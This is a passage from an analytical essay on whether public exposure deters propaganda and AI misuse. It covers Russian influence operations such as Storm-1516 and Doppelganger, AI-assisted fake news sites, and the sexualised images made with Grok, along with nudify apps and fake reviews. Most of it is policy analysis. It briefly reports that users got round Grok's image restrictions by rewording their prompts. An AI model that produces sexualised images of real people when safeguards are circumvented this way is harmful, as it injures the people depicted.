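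More sanctions followed in 2026. In May, Britain sanctioned 49 people who worked for the agency, including writers, translators and video makers. In October, Lyndell (2026), *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, published by the investigative outlet The Insider, described the officials and propagandists behind the operation. The EU added its own listings in November, which The Insider (2026) presented as following its investigations. Britain had already sanctioned 22 of the 24 employees on the EU's list, according to Martin. The EU listings had similar practical effects to the 2023 sanctions, but their new legal basis would let the EU ban transactions involving the agency's servers and network equipment.

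### Storm-1516 and John Mark Dougan

Storm-1516 specialises in staged scandals. According to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), a throwaway account or a paid "witness" posts a fake. Websites that look like news outlets then report it, and Russian state media, embassies and other networks spread it. Viginum counted 77 such operations between August 2023 and March 2025, 35 of which targeted Ukraine's leaders.

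John Mark Dougan, a former US sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia, supplied many of the false news sites. One of them, DCWeekly, posed as a Washington outlet and in late 2023 published an invented story that associates of President Zelenskyy had bought two yachts with American aid. Researchers at Clemson University and the BBC linked the site to Dougan that December.

DCWeekly is also the subject of one of the few studies to measure how AI affects a working propaganda operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) compared the site's output before and after September 2023, when it began using OpenAI's models to rewrite other outlets' articles. After the change, the site published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, American readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study covers only one site, and other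 changes at the same time could have contributed to the growth. But if AI makes it this easy to fill a news site, losing one to exposure matters less.

Dougan's backers replaced what they lost. In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank. The Treasury found that the GRU had paid for an AI server and a network of about 100 websites, and that the server was meant to avoid foreign hosting companies that would block the work. In 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that Dougan's network was running its own modified versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.

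In January 2025, researchers exposed around 100 fake news sites that Storm-1516 had set up before Germany's federal election. gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* reports that the operators then changed their method. They now usually build a throwaway site for each story and save large networks for major elections, such as the 175 or more sites they created for Moldova's. Exposing a throwaway site achieves very little, because its only story is already out.

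The official response grew firmer in 2025. The EU sanctioned several people behind Storm-1516, including Dougan, and in December Germany summoned the Russian ambassador over interference in the federal election. Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* that the operation still tried to stir up voters before the 2026 state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. In the two weeks before the US midterms, it released videos that falsely accused three Democratic Senate candidates of sexual assault or violence, YAC News reported. The videos about Sherrod Brown and Troy Jackson used real local news broadcasts dubbed with synthetic voices. Those about James Talarico used the name and likeness of a real former pupil.

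In November 2026 hackers published data from Dougan's devices. Hock found that the data confirmed the think tank's funding. The data also contained Dougan's messages with an associate whom earlier media reports had placed in GRU Unit 29155, which handles sabotage and political influence. In 2022 and 2023 the associate regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running the fake websites. It is too early to know how the operators will respond to the hack.

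Dougan's role may already have shrunk. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) presents the hacked messages as the story of a disinformation asset's rise and fall. gnidaproject found no clear evidence that Dougan ran Storm-1516's websites after 2024, although he probably still helped with content, since one video featured his voice. Exposure may have made him less useful, or his employers may have preferred someone else, but the operation did not depend on him.

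The operators of Storm-1516 also seem to count exposure as reach. gnidaproject attributes to them the internal report, which RFE/RL linked to the Social Design Agency, on the false story about a Dubai apartment for Zelenskyy's mother. A similar report covers the false claim that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had bought a villa in Marseille. Both emphasize the debunks and how far they spread. The authorship is disputed, and Laine and colleagues caution that many of the leaked files have no clear author, but the chats show that both reports reached Sofia Zakharova, the Kremlin official who oversees the agency's daily work. Whoever wrote the reports expected a Kremlin reader to care about debunks.

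### Operation Overload and the fact-checkers

The operators of Operation Overload email newsrooms and fact-checkers, often posing as concerned members of the public, and ask them to check a video that the operation itself has made. CheckFirst and Reset Tech described the practice in June 2024. EU DisinfoLab treats Operation Overload as a continuation of Matryoshka, an operation that produces fake videos in the style of real news outlets and tags fact-checkers on social media.

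The operators gain however the recipient reacts. A journalist who investigates the fake has less time to investigate more harmful ones, and one who publishes a debunk shows the fake to people who had never seen it. In the formula, these operators raise the chance of detection, *d*, as close to one as they can.

AI has made this kind of content cheaper to produce. In a 2025 follow-up, the same researchers counted 587 separate pieces from September 2024 to May 2025, compared with 230 in the twelve months to June 2024. They attributed much of the growth to AI tools that anyone can use. Fact-checkers' budgets have not grown comparably. EU DisinfoLab (2024) warned that each exposure of Doppelganger drew on small organisations' staff and legal budgets and could put researchers at risk. It concluded that defenders had damaged the operation but not stopped it.

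Newsrooms could reduce the operators' gain by describing the operation and its methods without checking every video the operators send. Rid similarly proposed asking whether a news report would give any covert operation more attention than it could have won alone. He thought some operations should be exposed only to specialists who can act on the information.

### What exposure takes away

Rid argued that governments and platforms should still expose operations, but in ways that remove the operators' accounts, domains and servers, because this sets the operators back and alarming headlines do not. Colley's *Counter-FIMI* (2026), a review for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, found evidence that such measures work in the short term. When the EU banned the Russian broadcaster RT in March 2022, visits to its site from search engines stopped, visits from social media fell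 by 70% and its worldwide traffic fell by 18%. RT then spent time and money building mirror sites and finding other ways around the ban.

Colley found no good evidence that disruption deters a well-funded state in the longer term, and quoted a description of its usual effect as "slowdowns rather than shutdowns". Many of Doppelganger's copied sites were crude, perhaps because their makers expected to lose them. Enforcement has also been poor. In 2026 the Social Design Agency could still use hosting in the Netherlands, advertising services in Ireland, and German cloaking services, which hide a site's real content from moderators.

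Rid expected the first leak to embarrass the agency in front of its funders, and the second leak suggests that it did. Zakharova sent questions for the agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze, and for Nikolay Tupikin, the head of Struktura. She asked why Gambashidze had taken notes at closed meetings, whether he had planned to share them, and whether either man worked for a foreign intelligence service. By June 2025, staff were physically disconnecting webcams and microphones from laptops and planning to switch to Russian-made VPNs. Someone was also reporting Gambashidze's movements to Zakharova.

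This is a real reputational cost, because the agency's only important audience thought less of it for its poor security. Nobody in the chats objected to the lying. The Kremlin still kept the agency on, and the plans for 2026 went ahead.

| Consequence | Example | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | The 163 reports that the agency listed | Reputational, but apparently a gain |
| Leak of internal files | Zakharova's questions to the agency's head | Reputational, with the client |
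| Blocked ads and accounts | Political ads in Germany, June 2024 | Disruption |
| Seized domains | The US seizures of September 2024 | Disruption |
| Sanctions on a company | The EU's listing of July 2023 | Legal |
| Sanctions on named staff | The 49 people listed by Britain in May 2026 | Legal, and reputational for staff with ties abroad |
| Diplomatic protest | Germany's summoning of the ambassador | Reputational, for the state |

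The formula can show when the gain from publicity outweighs the cost of disruption. Let *B* be the bonus that the contractor earns when the client accepts press coverage as proof of success, and *R* the cost of rebuilding after a takedown. The bonus requires someone to name the operation and the client to be impressed, but the rebuilding follows from detection alone. Exposure therefore pays the contractor when

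**d × a × b × B > d × R, which simplifies to a × b × B > R**

For the invented contractor described earlier, *a* was 0.7, *b* was 0.9 and the bonus was $200,000, so exposure is profitable if rebuilding costs less than $126,000. Because *d* cancels out, better detection doesn't change this threshold, only the size of the contractor's gain or loss. AI lowers the rebuilding cost, *R*, by making new sites and articles cheaper, which makes exposure more likely to be profitable.

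If a platform removes accounts without announcing it, the contractor has to rebuild and has no press coverage to show its client. But other platforms can't learn from the takedown, and governments have less evidence for sanctions.

### Intermediaries with something to lose

Operators in Moscow rely on people and companies elsewhere, who are often easier to shame. In 2024 a US indictment alleged that RT had secretly paid about $10 million to Tenet Media, an American company that published videos by political commentators. The company closed and YouTube deleted its channel, which had 316,000 subscribers. Legal pressure and disruption were probably the main causes, but an American company that sells political commentary also needs American viewers to believe its opinions are its own.

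Other intermediaries distanced themselves or carried on. The leaked chats mention plans to place pro-Russian views through Paul Vallely, a retired US general. Vallely told reporters that he did not recall the radio interview and had no formal relationship with any Russian entities. The files do not show that he knew whom he was dealing with. Jim Ferguson, a former Brexit Party candidate in Britain, spread the false story about the Dubai apartment in a post that drew about two million views, and left the post up after the story was debunked.

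Sanctions on individual translators and video makers exploit the same weakness. A Russian freelancer who hopes to travel, study or work in Europe has more to lose than the agency does. Colley thinks sanctions may deter some people from this work, though a state with money can usually find others.

### Whether Spamouflage fits

China's Spamouflage network has survived exposure for years. Graphika described it in 2019, and in 2023 Meta called it the largest known cross-platform covert influence operation in the world. According to Colley, it had spread across more than 50 platforms. Like Doppelganger, it continued at scale after major takedowns. OpenAI found signs of related work by Chinese police in 2025.

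Spamouflage's persistence fits the rule that exposure does little unless people at home object. Its operators appear to answer to Chinese security officials, and China's censors can keep foreign reports about it from the wider public. The Chinese police officers the US charged in 2023 were in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

There is no sign that Spamouflage, the Chinese network, benefits from exposure. Nobody has published a Chinese equivalent of the press lists kept by the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor. Status reports that a user polished with ChatGPT in 2025 suggest a bureaucracy that wants evidence of activity, which staff can supply with posts that nobody reads. Spamouflage operators may be indifferent to exposure, in which case *L* is near zero and only disruption hurts them. Journalists who publicise a Chinese network would then do less harm than those who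 publicise a Russian contractor.

### When a democracy gets caught

If accountability to a home audience restrains governments, exposure should hurt democracies more than other governments. The clearest test came in August 2022, when Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described a network of fake accounts, some with AI-generated faces, that promoted American views in the Middle East and Central Asia. Twitter and Meta had removed the accounts, and Meta later linked the network to people associated with the US military.

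The Pentagon reacted within weeks of the exposure. In September 2022 the Washington Post reported that Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy, had ordered military commands to account for all their covert online activity after the White House and other agencies raised concerns. A Facebook official had privately warned the Pentagon in 2020 that adversaries could find the accounts as easily as Facebook had. Public exposure seems to have produced a broader review than the private warning did. Moscow is not known to have conducted a comparable review after Doppelganger was exposed.

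The effect had limits. In June 2024 Reuters revealed that the US military had used fake accounts from 2020 to discredit China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines. The Biden administration had ordered an end to the vaccine messaging in spring 2021, three years before the public learned of it, so officials could stop an operation without public shame. Reuters also reported that a Pentagon audit had criticised the contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide the accounts' origin, a complaint similar to Zakharova's. The company still kept its client, as the Social Design Agency did, and in February 2024 it won a $493 million contract to continue this kind of work.

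In May 2024 OpenAI and Meta named Stoic, a Tel Aviv company, as the operator of fake accounts that praised Israel's conduct in Gaza, some of them using text from ChatGPT. The New York Times reported the following month that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the work for about $2 million, and that it had targeted American lawmakers. The ministry denied involvement. If the report is correct, the ministry was trying to deceive Americans, who could not vote its minister out.

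Voters can hold a democratic government to account only if they learn of the operation and object to it. Many may not mind if their government deceives foreigners, especially during a war. In the American case, the pressure came mainly from officials who worried about the country's credibility abroad. A government that presents itself as a defender of honest information has more reputation to lose than Russia, which has largely lost its own in Europe since invading Ukraine.

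### Who does the shaming

*The Geopolitics of Shaming* (Terman 2023) argues that criticism of a government's human rights record works best when it comes from a friendly government, because the accused government values the relationship. Criticism from a rival often backfires, because leaders can present it as an attack on the nation and win support at home by defying it. Governments nevertheless criticise their rivals most, since they risk little by doing so.

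Terman and Voeten (2018) studied the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments comment on one another's human rights records. They found that states went easier on their strategic partners, but governments were more likely to accept a recommendation if it came from a partner. Governments can accept these public recommendations without admitting to a secret operation. Moscow would find it harder to concede a point about Storm-1516, because that could mean admitting to one.

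Even so, Terman's theory fits much of the evidence on AI misuse. Nearly all the official attributions of Russian operations have come from the EU, Britain, the United States and other governments that Moscow treats as hostile. When Germany, one of those rivals, summoned the Russian ambassador in protest, the interference continued. President Trump's account removed the Obama video only after fellow Republicans objected. The theory suggests that criticism from governments Russia still courts, for example in Central Asia or Africa, might have more effect. But Colley notes that audiences in countries friendly to Russia or China may not believe such accusations, and their governments may not want to hear them.

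Egloff and Smeets (2021) argue in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that more public attribution of state hacking is not always better, and that a government should decide case by case what it wants to achieve and what might go wrong. By that standard, naming the Social Design Agency to freeze its assets or warn hosting companies has a clear purpose, but naming it in the hope of shaming the Kremlin does not, and may give the agency another entry for its list.

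## What exposure costs companies

A company depends on customers, investors, lenders and staff, who can usually take their money or labour elsewhere, so it seems to have more to lose from exposure than a contractor with one loyal client in Moscow. Economists have measured what companies lose when they are caught, and the loss depends heavily on whom the misconduct harmed.

### Fraud against investors and harm to outsiders

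Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursued for falsifying their accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large. The researchers defined this loss as the fall in the present value of future cash flows caused by lower sales and higher contracting and borrowing costs.

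Nobody can observe reputational loss directly, so researchers in one study calculated it as a remainder. They took the fall in a company's market value when its misconduct came out, then subtracted the part that corrected an inflated share price and the part that reflected legal penalties. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and a further $3.08, of which legal penalties accounted for $0.36 and lost reputation for about $2.71. The method's weakness is that it counts any cost the researchers failed to subtract as lost reputation.

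Exposure for pollution has a very different effect. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies also lost market value when news of a violation broke, but the losses were about the same size as the legal penalties, leaving almost nothing to attribute to reputation. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the study used 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and had documented fines for 148 of them. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result and found no significant reputational penalty in newer data either.

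The difference makes sense if reputation is mainly information that trading partners use to protect themselves. In a University of Washington release, Karpoff said the largest losses arise because firms that cheat lose customers and pay more for financing. A lender who learns that a borrower's accounts are false will charge more, even if it feels no indignation. But a customer who buys paint from a factory that poisoned a river still gets the same paint, and the people downstream are not customers who can stop buying.

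The consequence for law is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the chance that misconduct comes to light with the company's name attached, *F* the legal penalty, *k* the reputational loss as a multiple of that penalty, and *G* the gain. The company holds back when

**p × F × (1 + k) > G**

Suppose the misconduct earns $10 million and *p* is 20%. If *k* is 7.5, a fine of about $5.9 million is enough to deter it. If *k* is zero, the fine has to exceed $50 million. The real multiple varies from company to company, but a regulator who relies on bad publicity for most of the deterrence will set fines far too low when the victims are outsiders. Much AI misuse harms outsiders. For example, the person in a sexual deepfake is rarely the customer who paid for the tool.

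### Share prices after AI incidents

There is little evidence on how investors react to AI incidents. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Company value fell after the failures, and it fell more at small companies and in recent years. Accuracy failures reduced value the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. That order fits the fraud and pollution studies reasonably well, since an inaccurate service harms the customer who pays for it, while an unfair one often harms somebody else.

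*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average short-term loss of 21.04%, but from only five US companies, so one company's loss could dominate the average. For example, one loss of 60% and four of about 11% would produce the same figure. The loss across the whole financial industry was 0.13% over three days.

Executives also seem to feel reputational damage less than other costs. Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) describes a survey of 975 executives at companies with annual sales above $1 billion. Nearly every company that had introduced AI lost some money at first, often through compliance failures or flawed outputs. Fewer executives reported reputational or legal trouble.

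There is more evidence on what companies tell investors. The SEC requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. The companies disclosed the relevant type of risk, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

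The filings omitted the relevant risk in 42% of fraud and scam incidents, although these should worry the companies whose systems criminals use. In most of these incidents a user or third party had misused the system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, and the victims bore the loss. US law also largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Allmendinger and colleagues studied disclosures, not costs, so companies that omitted a risk may still have borne costs they never reported. Their matched sample also underrepresents malicious use, which made up 43% of the 9,001 incidents they collected but only 8% of those they could match, partly because the records named no responsible organisation in 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious-use cases.

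### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot built by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX has since absorbed and renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. It is available on X, Musk's social network. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the state of Virginia alleges that xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images in December 2025. Users uploaded photographs of real people, mostly women, and asked Grok to undress them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children.

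Exposure was unusually complete because Grok posted many of the images on X in reply to users' requests, where anyone could see them and see which product had made them. That put the chances of detection (*d*), of naming the company (*a*) and of belief (*b*) all close to one. Any restraint then depended on *L*, the loss the company's home audience would impose.

The company contested who was to blame. In early January 2026, X warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). In July, xAI sued a user in South Carolina, accusing him of making child sexual abuse material with the chatbot, while other plaintiffs were suing xAI, arguing that the company itself was responsible (Stanciuc, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, 2026). By November,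 xAI had brought at least three cases against users.

A good deal of evidence suggests that this problem went beyond a few bad users. xAI had advertised Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems refuse, and Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argued that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the final quarter of that year.

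### How advertisers and investors reacted

Advertisers barely reacted. Spitfire News noted "remarkably little response" from them in January 2026, and The Media Leader's *Inside the Grok CSAM scandal* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material) described brands torn between leaving X and political pressure to spend there. Digiday's *X's advertiser base is beginning to resemble its pre-Musk era* (2026) uses Sensor Tower data to list the ten largest US advertisers on X so far that year. Two were xAI and SpaceX. Seven of the other eight, including Comcast, Google and American Express, increased their spending over the previous year, and the NBA kept its spending steady.

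X's advertising business was recovering from a very low base. Its advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024 as partners left, long before the image scandal. Digiday's *X claims an ad comeback, reality proves out a different thesis* suggests that many returning advertisers spent the bare minimum, to ease tensions with an owner who had threatened some of them with legal action. The companies most sensitive to bad publicity had probably already gone, so fewer of them were left to leave over the scandal. The remaining advertisers could have left easily, because advertisers generally have no long-term commitments to X, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market listing.

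Investors had even less reason to leave. xAI announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January 2026, in the middle of the outcry, although its backers had presumably made their decisions earlier. SpaceX acquired xAI the following month and prepared to go public at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, according to The Jerusalem Post. In its prospectus, SpaceX warned investors that Grok's "Spicy" mode could bring "reputational damage, user or advertiser backlash", as PC Gamer reported. It also warned that inquiries into abusive images could lead to a loss of access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past", according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

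In May, SpaceX had reserved more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026). That sum covers more than Grok, and it is only about 0.03% of the company's planned valuation. Swift (2026) reports in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* that the company disclosed the $350 million in its first quarterly results.

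The merger probably weakened reputational cost as a brake. About a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025 came from US federal agencies, which buy launches and satellite services and had no need to care how a chatbot altered photographs. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, judged in January that the scandal would hardly concern Musk as long as he kept the support of the American government.

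Some of the women in the images used X themselves, but they could punish xAI only by leaving the platform and losing their followers. People who wanted such images had a reason to stay. Le Monde reported in March 2026 that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. If they are right, *L* was negative for X, but no court has yet confirmed the suspicion.

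### Which restrictions followed which pressure

AP News (2026) reported on 9 January that Grok had restricted image generation and editing to paying users after a global backlash. Indonesia became the first country to block Grok on 10 January, so the temporary bans there and in Malaysia cannot explain the restriction, although AsiaOne presents it as a response to them and to investigations elsewhere. The company may have expected the bans. Officials in Britain, France, Germany, India and Australia were threatening action at the same time as the public outcry, so it is impossible to say how much of the change was due to embarrassment.

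The restriction also cost the company little. Virginia argued that it "simply made that generation profitable". A paywall has a deterrent effect because payment details make subscribers easier to trace, but it does not make the images less abusive.

Apple applied the most specific pressure. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes Apple's letter to three US senators about its actions in January. Apple found that X and Grok both violated its rules, and it demanded a plan for moderating content. It rejected the first update because the changes "didn't go far enough", then decided that X had largely fixed its problems but Grok had not. Apple warned that it might remove Grok, and approved a later version after further changes. In the same period, xAI limited the editing of images of real people and blocked image generation in certain jurisdictions.

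| Pressure | Kind | What xAI or X did |
|---|---|---|
| Public outcry and official threats, early January 2026 | Reputational and legal | Limited image generation to paying users |
| Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, from 10 January | Ban | Later blocked image generation in certain jurisdictions |
| Apple's rejections and threat of removal, January | Loss of distribution | Submitted stricter versions until Apple approved one |
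| Investigations in Britain, Ireland and the EU | Legal | SpaceX warned investors of lost markets |
| Lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon, 23 November | Legal | Said that it adjusts protections "as abusers change tactics" |

The order of events suggests that the threat to xAI's distribution had more effect than the public outcry, though the two are connected. The three senators demanded that Apple and Google remove both apps, in a statement published by Senator Ron Wyden's office, and advocacy groups made the same demand. Apple sells phones to parents and promotes its store as safe, so it had a reputation to protect that xAI lacked. Public criticism may therefore have restrained xAI by putting pressure on Apple. But Apple might have enforced its rules without the criticism, and it kept its threat to xAI private.

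None of this stopped the misuse entirely. NBC News found in January that users could still get around some of the restrictions by rewording their prompts. In March Musk said anything allowed in an R-rated film was allowed in Grok's image generator. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that the platform still carried sexualised deepfakes.

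### Companies that pulled back sooner

Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, changed its chatbot without being legally ordered to. It launched the chatbot, My AI, in February 2023. A Washington Post columnist told My AI he was 15, and it advised him on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis at a party. On 4 April Snap announced new safeguards. Allmendinger and colleagues count this among the changes that followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press rather than disclosure to investors. They also found that Snap's filings largely did not disclose the chatbot's risks.

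Google gave up more in February 2024, when it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people. Users had been sharing historically inaccurate images, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. No court or regulator had ordered the pause, and Google took about six months to begin restoring the feature. Musk, one of the loudest critics, called Gemini's biased answers "extremely alarming", a remark Indicator recalled when his own chatbot was in trouble.

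Both companies faced criticism from people they wanted as customers. Snapchat has many teenage users, whose parents can make them delete it, and the Gemini pictures embarrassed Google in front of the businesses and consumers it was trying to sell AI to. The pictures were also inaccurate, and Song and colleagues found accuracy failures to be the most costly type. Unlike the other two companies, xAI had built its brand on refusing to set limits, so strict safeguards would have disappointed some of the customers it had set out to attract.

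These two cases became known because the companies publicly backed down, and Snap kept its product and only added filters. They show that criticism alone can quickly change a generative product, but not how often this happens.

### Companies whose customers want the misuse

"Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Their customers want exactly what critics condemn. Prospective customers learn from news coverage that the product exists and works, so *k*, the reputational multiple, is at most zero and may be negative. The people in the pictures are outsiders who never chose to deal with the company.

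*Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026), from Senator Ossoff's office, cites reports that nudify websites make millions of dollars and that Apple and Google had hosted dozens of nudify apps. It also says that some victims were "scared" to come to school. The senator wrote to Apple because Apple, unlike an obscure app seller, has customers who would object.

Legal action can reach some sellers directly. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024, and by the following summer ten of the sites were offline or inaccessible in California. Criticism from people who would never use the sites had not closed them. Sellers also depend on app stores, advertising networks, payment companies and web hosts, any of which can cut them off without a court order.

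A general-purpose developer like xAI falls somewhere between Snap and these sellers. Unlike nudify sellers, it has customers with no interest in fake nudes, since most people use Grok for other things, and bad publicity could in principle drive those customers away.

### Fake reviews and invented endorsers

Companies that use AI to deceive their own customers should be easier to shame, because those customers can stop paying them. In November 2023 the news site Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews under invented bylines with AI-generated portraits. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, deleted the articles and ended its arrangement with AdVon Commerce, the contractor that supplied them. AdVon maintained that humans had written the text. The commercial value of the magazine's name depended on readers' trust, and the publisher could retreat more easily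 because it could blame the contractor.

A shop with no recognisable name has much less reputation to lose. A shopper who spots a suspicious review of a cheap phone charger will probably buy another charger and forget the seller, so the seller loses only a few dollars. Rivals who suspect the deception may copy it. Advertisers who fake celebrity endorsements with deepfakes also lose little when exposed, and they are often fraudsters who never expected a second sale.

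Regulators have stepped in, with uneven results. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of supplying a tool that generated detailed reviews with little relation to what the user had typed. Some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to stop offering the tool, but in December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, set the order aside. A separate FTC rule, in force since October 2024, still bans fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and allows civil penalties.

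Rytr's position resembles that of the nudify sellers, since customers who wanted fake reviews had no reason to object to a tool that wrote them. Exposure would have hurt the businesses that posted the reviews more than Rytr, because they needed shoppers to believe them. But a journalist or regulator can find one software company far more easily than thousands of its users.

### Telling shame from fear of the law

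Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI nudification tools under its AI Act. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two. A seller with an annual turnover of €3 million would risk at most €210,000, and only if somebody could find the seller and collect the fine. For sellers outside Europe, the ban's main effect may be to give app stores and hosts a legal reason to drop them.

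Enforcement is the obvious weakness. The EU already had the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December, almost a year after the images appeared. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another prohibition more than it needed to use its existing powers.

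The ban also makes reputational restraint harder to detect, because a company that now removes a nudify feature in Europe has a sufficient legal reason to do so. If a company removes the feature only in countries that forbid it, the law is the likely cause. A worldwide removal suggests some concern for reputation, although the company may also prefer to run a single version or may be following an app store's rules. xAI's decision in January 2026 to block image generation only in certain jurisdictions looks like a response to governments.

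## Anonymous people and identities that cost little to replace

People direct their disapproval at an identity they recognise, such as a name, an account or a face, so someone who returns under a different identity escapes it. A person who posts under a made-up name can drop it in minutes, whereas the publisher of Sports Illustrated could not simply drop the magazine's name after the scandal over invented reviewers.

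If exposure reaches only the made-up identity, *L*, the loss in the formula for expected reputational cost, can't exceed the cost of an equally useful replacement. Suppose a seller's good ratings on a trading site are worth $5,000 in future sales, but the seller can buy an equally well-rated account for $50. Exposure then costs the seller $50, however angry the customers are.

Reputation restrains people whose identity would be hard to replace, whether or not it is their legal one, so anonymity alone does not remove this restraint. Brennan and Pettit (2004), in a philosophical paper on esteem and the Internet, assume that people want others to think well of them and dislike being thought badly of. Someone who has used the same pseudonym for ten years can care about its good name even if nobody knows who is behind it.

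### Why free names make newcomers suspect

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled a community whose members can freely change their names. Each round, members meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. In every round, a share *α* of the members leaves and newcomers replace them.

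When members cannot change their names, a mild rule of cooperating with everybody except those who cheated in the previous round keeps everyone honest. A cheater gains 1 extra point today. In the next round, the cheater has to cooperate while the partner cheats, and so loses 1 point instead of earning 1, a difference of 2. The cheater suffers this loss only if he or she is still a member. If a share α of the members leaves in each round, the expected loss is 2 × (1 − α). Cheating brings no net gain as long as this is at least 1, so the rule works unless more than half the members leave in each round.

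The rule fails when people can change names freely, because a cheat can take the extra point, pick a new name and meet cooperative partners again as an apparent newcomer. Members could threaten to cheat one another forever if anyone cheats once, but then one malicious person or one typing error would end cooperation across the whole community.

The remaining solution is to make it unpleasant to be new. Friedman and Resnick call this paying your dues. Veterans cheat newcomers with probability *q*, and newcomers put up with it. In a large community where mistakes are rare, cheating and then changing names stops paying when

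**q × (1 − α) × (2 − α) ≥ 1**

If a tenth of the members leave each round, *q* has to be about 58%, so veterans cheat honest newcomers in most of their meetings. The community loses about 5% of the points that full cooperation would have earned. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better, so a community where people can shed a bad record has to distrust newcomers.

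They illustrated this with a support group for about 400 parents of premature babies. A girl who called herself Kim, and said she was 15, deceived the group for months. Many parents then stopped posting, and the group asked members for information so that a coordinator could confirm they had premature children. The suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

Charging for each new name would also deter cheats, but people value money differently. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a given sum matters a hundred times more to poor members than to wealthy ones. A fee large enough to keep the wealthy honest would cost the poor more than 100 points, and they can expect to gain only about 10 from their whole membership, so they would never join. A platform that sold verified accounts would have a similar problem, because a state-funded propagandist can afford the fee more easily than a student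 can.

Friedman and Resnick preferred limiting each person to one pseudonym per community. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and certifies a pseudonym, using a cryptographic method that prevents it from learning which pseudonym it certified. Members would stay anonymous but could not return under a new name with a clean record. The scheme depends on the intermediary's identity checks, and a propaganda firm with a hundred employees could still collect a hundred pseudonyms.

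### Accounts used once

The operators of Secondary Infektion, which ran from Russia between January 2014 and early 2020, abandoned most of their accounts after a single post. In *Secondary Infektion at a Glance*, the research firm Graphika counted at least 2,500 pieces of content in seven languages on more than 300 platforms. One persona, "Chris Woods", posted the same story on two forums on the same day, one of them for Pakistan's civil service. The story claimed that British intelligence was backing the Democrats in the 2018 midterms.

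As with Storm-1516's throwaway sites, exposing such an account does no harm to its operator. Graphika could not name the organisation responsible either, so nobody lost standing under a real name. But the operation struggled to get any measurable engagement. The model roughly predicts this, because readers have little reason to trust an account with no history, although obscure forums and unconvincing stories may explain the low engagement just as well.

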